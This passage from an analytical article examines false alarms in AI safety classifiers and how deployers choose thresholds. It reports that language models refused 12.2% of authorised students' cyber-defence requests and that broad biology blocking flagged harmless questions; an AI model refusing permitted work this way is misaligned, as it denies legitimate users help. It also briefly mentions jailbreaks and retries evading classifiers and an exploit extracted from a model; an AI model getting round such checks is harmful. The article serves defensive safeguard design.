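Live data rarely comes with trustworthy labels, but a competition can supply them. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes how Scale, an AI data and evaluation company, studied 2,390 interactions with language models at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students defend live computer systems against attacks by professionals. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so the researchers could count every refusal as a mistake without guessing at intent.

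The models refused 12.2% of the requests, or about 290. The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". Campbell concludes that vocabulary was the strongest signal in the data. That is plausible, since detectors also reacted to single words in the NotInject tests, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the task. A request that mentions a payload usually concerns a riskier task than one about log files, which may explain some of the difference.

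To test the effect of claiming authorisation, the researchers removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) from prompts without changing the task. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that models treat a claim of permission as a sign that the task is dangerous. According to the post, the researchers rewrote prompts that models had refused, but it doesn't explain why the starting rate was 21.8% instead of 100%. If 21.8% is the refusal rate when the same prompts were run again, most of the original refusals disappeared on the second try.

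The models themselves made these refusals, so the 12.2% is not the false positive rate of any safety classifier. A classifier in front of the same models could only add refusals.

The study is still useful for classifiers, because developers could test them on realistic borderline requests like these. Such requests would be a harder test than sentences written around suspicious words, since the defenders were doing real technical work under pressure. But no one asking for help in a competition is malicious, while some people in ordinary security traffic are, so a classifier that passed every request of this kind would miss attacks.

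The result on authorisation also shows the limits of what a classifier can learn from text. Training one to pass requests that mention permission would be easy, but it would also let through attackers who make the same claim. Anthropic considers it a weakness of the model behind Fable 5.1 that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Campbell's proposal avoids this problem because the system signals authorisation, so the classifier doesn't rely on words in a prompt.

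### Making a false alarm less harmful

A developer can reduce the harm from false alarms without changing the classifier, most simply by telling users when their requests are flagged. Users can then rephrase the request, switch to another product or report the error, and they won't mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's. But attackers can also see from the notice which attempts failed, which is partly why Anthropic hid one safeguard. A visible classifier therefore has to withstand more probing.

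Falling back to a weaker model helps more, but only where it happens automatically. According to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic's apps do this, but its main programming interface blocks the request unless developers set up the fallback themselves. In the exam-question test, Opus returned error messages instead of answers, and the tester warned that one such error could stop a whole job shared by several AI agents.

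A fallback model also has to be good enough for legitimate users but too weak to help attackers much. In cybersecurity, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed almost the same as its fallback, Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired on all the capability tests. A defender whose request is wrongly flagged therefore loses whatever capability Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8. Using a better fallback reduces that loss, as when Opus 5 took over flagged biology requests, but it gives attackers the better model too.

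Verified access applies different rules to users the developer has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved users certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work, and the company plans to add Mythos-class models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the other safeguards in place.

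Vetting should make attacks rarer among the people admitted, so each block in that group is more likely to be a mistake. Under the cost formula from the section on base rates, that justifies more lenient rules for the group. Some risk remains, because an approved account can be stolen and an approved user can have bad intentions.

Vetting is also slow and leaves people out. In June Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. On 1 September it announced that the life sciences program had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States. A student team like those in Scale's study, or a small laboratory abroad, may need access just as much but find it harder to get.

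### The argument over broad blocking

Anthropic defends the strict launch because it had no precise biology classifier ready and estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate. In the meantime, people who never asked about biology could use the new model.

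The possible harm was also severe. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) describes the fear that free access could make it easier to carry out advanced cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Harmful biology is hard to recognise because legitimate research can involve similar work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this similarity by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research.

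The fallback strengthens this case. Opus 4.8 was the most capable model Anthropic offered to the general public before Fable 5, so a biologist whose request went to Opus was no worse off than on the day before the launch. A delay would have kept everyone else on Opus too. But a developer whose request returned an error, or a team whose automated job stopped halfway, did lose something, because the fallback didn't work for them.

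One critic, Campbell, argues that strict safeguards slow down only defenders, because attackers face no equivalent constraints. Anthropic assumes instead that its strongest models offer help attackers can't get elsewhere. Broad blocking denies attackers something valuable only if other models or tools don't offer the same help. That may differ between fields, and it changes whenever a competitor releases a comparable model.

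Some of the false alarms, such as blocks on a definition of protein and a question about giraffes, have no good defence on either premise, because the answers wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic's reply is that launching with a crude classifier meant accepting these flags, which is fair only if the crude classifier caught substantially more dangerous requests than a narrower one would have. Outsiders can see some of what biologists lost, but without detection rates for the two classifiers they can't tell how much safety Anthropic gained.

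## Choosing a threshold and a target

The dispute over Fable 5's launch rules was about how many false alarms are worth accepting to stop one more attack. Every deployer answers that question, knowingly or not, by setting a threshold. A deployer can cap the false positive rate and catch as many attacks as possible within that limit, set a minimum detection rate and accept the false alarms that follow, or weight both kinds of error and minimise the weighted total.

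These rules can lead to different thresholds for the same classifier. Suppose it handles a million requests, including 1,000 attacks, and its developer has tested three thresholds. Each threshold's name below gives its detection rate and false positive rate, so 95/1 catches 95% of attacks and blocks 1% of benign requests.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 99/5 | 10 | 49,950 |
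| 95/1 | 50 | 9,990 |
| 80/0.1 | 200 | 999 |

A false positive limit of 0.1% leads to a threshold that detects 80% of attacks, while requiring at least 99% detection leads to one with a 5% false positive rate. Minimising the total harm from missed attacks and false alarms can lead to any of the candidate thresholds, depending on how much harm a missed attack does.

### Fixing a false positive budget

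*PromptShield* and Tehabsim and colleagues both argue for this rule, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. A deployer who follows it doesn't need to know the base rate or the harm of a miss. It's also fairly easy to check that the classifier stays within the budget, because benign requests are plentiful and the people who send them aren't trying to evade it. A new jailbreak can suddenly lower the detection rate without changing the false positive rate.

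*PromptShield* argues for a very low false positive rate, and its case depends on where the detector runs. An application developer can run it on one product's requests, or a model provider can run it on everything, including ordinary chat. Chat messages carry almost no risk of prompt injection, so nearly every flag on them is wrong. If chat makes up 90% of a provider's requests and the detector flags 0.1% of benign requests of every kind, about 90% of the false alarms will be on chat messages. A provider therefore needs a lower false positive rate than a single application does.

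The weakness of a false positive budget is that it doesn't account for missed attacks. The same 0.1% could be used for a filter for insults and a filter for nerve agents. In the example, this budget favors catching 80% of attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate over catching 95% at a 1% rate, which blocks 8,991 fewer benign requests but misses 150 more attacks. That is the better choice only if a missed attack does less harm than about 60 false blocks. A team that copies the 0.1% from a research paper may never have considered whether this is true for its own filter.

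### Fixing a minimum detection rate

A minimum detection rate suits harms so severe that missing one attack is worse than blocking almost any number of harmless questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar approach, although it doesn't give a minimum for the classifiers as a whole. Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were likely benign, and made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

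A wide margin also protects against jailbreaks that make a request look less harmful but not harmless. In the bell-curve model from the first section, if a jailbreak lowers every attack's score by one standard deviation, the better classifier's detection rate falls from 97% to 80% at a false positive rate of 5%, and from 66% to 28% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Anthropic makes a similar argument without giving numbers. It expects most jailbreaks to be minor ones that unblock requests inside the margin, where little is harmful, but not the requests it most wants to stop.

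A deployer can measure detection only on attacks that somebody has already recorded. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for OpenAI's older models o3 and o4-mini blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, which did not account for users who try again with different wording. Even if each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one prompt through in 53 attempts.

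The rule also has no natural stopping point. In the example, moving from a 95% detection rate with 1% false positives to a 99% detection rate with 5% false positives stops 40 more attacks and blocks 39,960 more benign requests. Stopping the last ten attacks could require blocking almost all requests.

A deployer can end up applying the rule to a harm that isn't grave. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

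Yet when Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. By that account, attackers gained almost nothing new from the misses, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The suspension still badly hurt Anthropic and its customers, so a high minimum may have made sense for the company even if it prevented little harm from attacks. A deployer setting a minimum should state whose losses it is counting.

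### Minimising expected cost

The formula for total harm from the section on base rates requires only the ratio between the two kinds of harm. Let k be the number of false blocks that do as much harm as one missed attack. The table gives the total harm at each threshold, measured in false blocks.

| | k = 10 | k = 300 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/5 | 50,050 | 52,950 | 149,950 |
| 95/1 | 10,490 | 24,990 | 509,990 |
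| 80/0.1 | 2,999 | 60,999 | 2,000,999 |

Comparing neighbouring thresholds shows where the best choice changes. Moving from 80/0.1 to 95/1 blocks 8,991 more benign requests and stops 150 more attacks, or about 60 false blocks per extra attack stopped. Moving from 95/1 to 99/5 blocks 999 more benign requests for each extra attack stopped. So 80/0.1 is best if k is below about 60, 95/1 if k is between about 60 and 999, and 99/5 if k is above 999.

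If k is below 1.25, the deployer is better off with no classifier. If k is above about 95,000, the deployer should block every request, which in practice means closing the product or the topic. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at the launch of Fable 5 makes sense only if k is about that high.

Most classifiers can use any threshold, so the same comparison applies to very small steps. Suppose a slightly lower threshold raises the detection rate D by ΔD and the false positive rate F by ΔF. With a base rate of π, the step prevents harm of π × ΔD × cost of a miss and adds harm of (1 − π) × ΔF × cost of a false block. It is worth taking as long as the first amount is larger. At the best threshold the two are equal, which gives

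ΔD / ΔF = (1 − π) / π × 1 / k

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. For a well-behaved classifier, the curve is steep near the left edge, where the threshold is high, and flattens towards the right. With 1 attack in 1,000 and k = 60, the slope at the best point is 999 / 60, or about 17, so the deployer should keep lowering the threshold while each extra percentage point in the false positive rate adds at least 17 percentage points to the detection rate. If attacks are ten times rarer, the required slope is about ten times as steep and the best threshold is higher. In the example, the break-even values of k rise to about 600 and 9,999.

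A simpler version applies when the classifier outputs a reliable probability p that a request is an attack. Blocking it prevents an expected harm of p × k and causes an expected harm of 1 − p, so the deployer should block when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

For k = 60 that is 1.6%, and for k = 999 it is 0.1%. A threshold of 0.5, a common default, is right only if a miss is as bad as one false block. But scores are rarely reliable in this sense. A classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign requests will greatly overstate the probability of an attack in live traffic, so its scores need correcting before anyone uses this version.

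The best threshold also changes when the classifier improves. With 1 attack in 1,000 and k = 60, the weaker of the two bell-curve classifiers from the first section should run at 57% detection and a 0.9% false positive rate, and the better one at 83% and 0.5%. Switching to the better classifier therefore reduces both missed attacks and false alarms. A team that kept the old false positive rate would catch even more attacks, but at k = 60 the extra detections wouldn't justify the extra false alarms.

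### Where the cost of a miss comes from

The difficulty with this rule is estimating k. Suppose a false block wastes $1 of someone's time, one missed fraud request in 1,000 leads to a successful fraud, and each fraud costs the victim $10,000. A miss then costs $10 on average, so k is 10. For a weapons-related request, suppose a miss has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that costs a trillion dollars, which makes k a million. If the chance is one in a billion, k is 1,000, almost exactly the break-even point between 95/1 and 99/5. No available evidence can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, so someone who already prefers a threshold can easily find a probability to justify it.

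Some evidence can narrow the estimate for more common harms. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. The answers came from small open models, so the share may be higher for more capable models. Still, treating every successful jailbreak as a real-world harm could overstate k by a factor of ten or more.

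Developers also lack a common scale for the harm of a miss. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity, and began drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. These grades wouldn't give a value of k, but developers could use them to show that one kind of miss is far worse than another.

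Automated tuning makes the weights explicit, but they can still be wrong. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) used software to choose among 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings for a small language model. The software minimised a weighted sum, with 0.4 on successful malware requests, 0.4 on successful jailbreaks, 0.1 on harmful responses to benign prompts and 0.1 on delay. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and malware requests and jailbreaks are equally common, these weights taken at face value count one missed attack about as heavily as 8,000 false blocks.

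Abdulkadir says the weights are hand-picked and recommends treating the objectives separately in a real deployment. The benign term, which is the share of benign prompts whose final answers the classifier labels harmful, is a more serious problem. It was 42% with no filter running, when the system couldn't have blocked anything, and fell to 22% with a filter that replaces suspicious answers with refusals. So the score seems to reward the filter for some of the false blocks it should penalise.

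A rough range for k is often enough to choose a threshold. A deployer who is confident that k is between 100 and 900 should choose 95/1. If they know only that k is between 10 and 10,000, they might still choose 95/1 as a hedge, because at either end of that range it causes about 3.5 times as much harm as the best threshold, while the other two thresholds can cause 13 to 17 times as much.

A deployer can combine the rules, using rough estimates of how bad each kind of error is to find a sensible region of the curve, a false positive budget to give staff a limit they can monitor, and a minimum detection rate to guard against the gravest harms. Sometimes no threshold meets both the budget and the minimum detection rate. In the example, none gives 95% detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The deployer then needs a better classifier, a narrower policy or a milder action than a block.

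### The figures in use

Published targets look easy to compare because all of them are small percentages, but they are shares of different things.

| Figure | Share of what | How the developers or researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, *PromptShield* | Benign test prompts, both chat and application requests | Budget for comparing detectors |
| 1% and 5%, Tehabsim and colleagues | Benign prompts used to set the threshold | Budgets for comparing detectors |
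| 0.1%, Cunningham and colleagues | WildChat conversations | Calibration of thresholds before red teaming |
| 0.05%, Cunningham and colleagues | All production queries, whether rightly or wrongly flagged | Measured result |
| Under 5%, Anthropic | Fable 5 sessions with at least one fallback, whether right or wrong | Average from early data |

The false positive limits used in research are conventions. Tehabsim and colleagues used 5% to compare their results with earlier work, and 1% as a stricter limit closer to what a product would need. Neither figure comes from a calculation of harm, and their tests on real messages showed that neither guarantees the false positive rate users will see.

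Anthropic set its thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a reference dataset. The systems that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated this way all refused less than 0.1% of production queries, but a deployer with more specialised users could see a rate above 0.1%.

The 5% for Fable 5 is a share of sessions and the 0.1% is a share of requests, so they can't be compared directly. If flags were independent, a flag rate of 0.26% per request would interrupt 5% of 20-request sessions, and a rate of 0.05% would interrupt 5% of 100-request sessions. The 0.1% rate would interrupt 5% of sessions if each had about 51 requests. In practice, flags cluster on certain users and topics, so the conversion is different for every product.

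Some published safeguard figures and assessments are not targets. OpenAI's biorisk monitor had a 98.7% detection rate on simulated prompts, but CADE's account doesn't include a matching false positive rate. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about resistance to attack, so another deployer can't use it to decide how many false alarms to accept.

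A target copied from one product can be wrong for another even if the percentages measure the same thing, because the products' other defences differ. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a system that combines the model's trained refusals, safety classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats. OpenAI put further work into the model's own refusals for Astra. If that work meant the model refused nine in ten of the attacks the classifier misses, up from half, the average miss would do a fifth as much harm. A k of 1,500 would fall to 300, and the best threshold in the example would move from 99/5 to 95/1, with 39,960 fewer false blocks per million requests.

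### Reasonable ranges for four situations

The ranges below are judgements. The arithmetic and test results limit which ranges are sensible, but they can't determine how much interruption users should tolerate or how much harm a missed attack would do.

| Situation | False positives | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 0.05% to 0.1% of ordinary requests, up to 5% of borderline ones | As high as the budget allows |
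| Filter for weapons-related harm | Up to 5% of benign requests on the topic, up to 0.1% of all benign requests | At least 95% of each known type of attack |
| Tool for security professionals | 0.1% to 0.3% of users' real requests | High for clearly harmful tasks only |
| Classifier that only escalates | 5% to 10% if the second check is automatic, far less if people do it | At least 99% of recorded attacks |

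For a general chatbot, a false positive rate of 0.1% means a false block in about 2% of 20-request sessions, and 0.05% means one in about 1%. Treating this as tolerable is a judgement. Cunningham and colleagues show that a classifier covering one group of dangers can achieve such rates, but a chatbot with several classifiers has to divide the allowed rate among them. The cost rule leads to a similar choice under plausible assumptions. With 1 attack in 10,000 and k = 100, 80/0.1 is the best threshold in the example by that rule. The 5% limit for borderline requests follows the limit that Sharma and colleagues set for added refusals on OR-Bench.

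A filter for weapons-related harm should start from a target detection rate. If 1 request in 100,000 is a serious attempt and a miss is as bad as a million false blocks, the 99/5 threshold in the example does the least expected harm, even though attacks are rare. The false alarms can be limited to a small part of the product's traffic. If 2% of benign requests concern biology or chemistry, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of those and no other benign requests, it flags 0.1% of all benign requests. The 5% rate is still a heavy burden on researchers, but it is easier to defend if flagged requests go to a capable fallback model.

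While no precise classifier exists, a broader block may be justified, like the one Anthropic imposed on biology because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". The deployer should set a date for narrowing it. The 95% minimum is also too weak on its own because an attacker can retry, so the deployer needs red-team results too.

A false positive rate averaged over ordinary chat is nearly useless for security professionals, because much of their legitimate work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. The suggested range is based on the share of tasks that are falsely blocked. If a task involves 20 checks and the deployer wants false blocks in at most 5% of tasks, the limit is about 0.26%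 per check. With 100 checks, it is 0.05%, which is below the range in the table.

Such rates may be unattainable for a classifier that sees only the text of requests from unverified users. Verified access makes them more realistic. If k is 300 and vetting reduces attacks from 1 in 1,000 requests to 1 in 10,000, the threshold with the lowest expected loss in the example moves from 95/1 to 80/0.1. The deployer can then reserve its strictest blocks for tasks such as building a complete chain of exploits.

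Another option is to answer in less detail. In its safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI argues that a yes-or-no decision to refuse works badly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer its policy allows, and reports that it is safer, especially on requests with both good and bad uses, than o3, which was trained to refuse. This changes the model rather than the classifier, but fewer decisions then depend on a blocking threshold.

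A classifier that only escalates can flag far more requests, because its false alarms mostly use computing time. It needs a high minimum detection rate, because the attacks it misses never reach a later check. The range of 5% to 10% is close to the shares of traffic escalated by the two cascades of Cunningham and colleagues. The 99% minimum is a judgement, and a deployer whose second check uses little computing time could reasonably set it higher. If people do the second check, their time limits how many requests the classifier can flag. Ten reviewers who each spend eight hours a day on flags, at a minute per flag, can handle 4,800 a day, or 0.48% of a million daily requests.

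### What a usable report contains

A buyer or regulator should be able to recalculate the trade-off with different weights for missed attacks and false alarms. The invented report below describes a classifier that blocks requests to a general assistant. All limits are 95% confidence limits.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.62, the score that 1% of 20,000 labelled benign requests from September 2026 reached |
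| False positives, ordinary requests | 104 of 10,000 new requests: 1.0% (0.9% to 1.3%) |
| False positives, borderline requests | 80 of 1,000: 8.0% (6.5% to 9.8%) |
| Detection, plain harmful requests | 495 of 500: 99% (97.7% to 99.6%) |
| Detection, publicly shared jailbreaks | 485 of 500: 97% (95.1% to 98.2%) |
| Detection, new red-team jailbreaks | 40 of 50: 80% (67% to 89%) |
| Assumed base rate | 1 attack in 1,000, plausibly from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 |
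| Next check | 1 January 2027, or on any change to the model, classifier or policy |

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend several of these entries: the data behind the threshold, the false positive rate on realistic traffic, and detection for each family of attacks. Reporting each family separately matters here because pooling the three sets gives 97% detection, which hides the much weaker result on new jailbreaks. The result on new jailbreaks is also the least certain, because it comes from only 50 attacks.

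Confidence limits account only for chance variation within the test. Tehabsim and colleagues estimated theirs with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the test results and measures how much the rates vary. They warn that these intervals don't show how a detector will perform on untested jailbreaks. A report should therefore give the dates and sources of the attacks it used.

The report should give a range of base rates because few deployers know their own. At the rates in the example report, with 95% of live attacks caught, precision would be about 8% at 1 attack in 1,000 but only 0.9% at 1 in 10,000. The report should also name the action that follows a flag, because 8% precision has very different consequences if a flag triggers a block than if it triggers an automatic second check.

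Three months between checks is a judgement call and may be too long for a new product. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology rules after 59 days and its cybersecurity classifier within the first month. After each replacement, any error rates measured for that classifier at launch no longer applied to the one in use.
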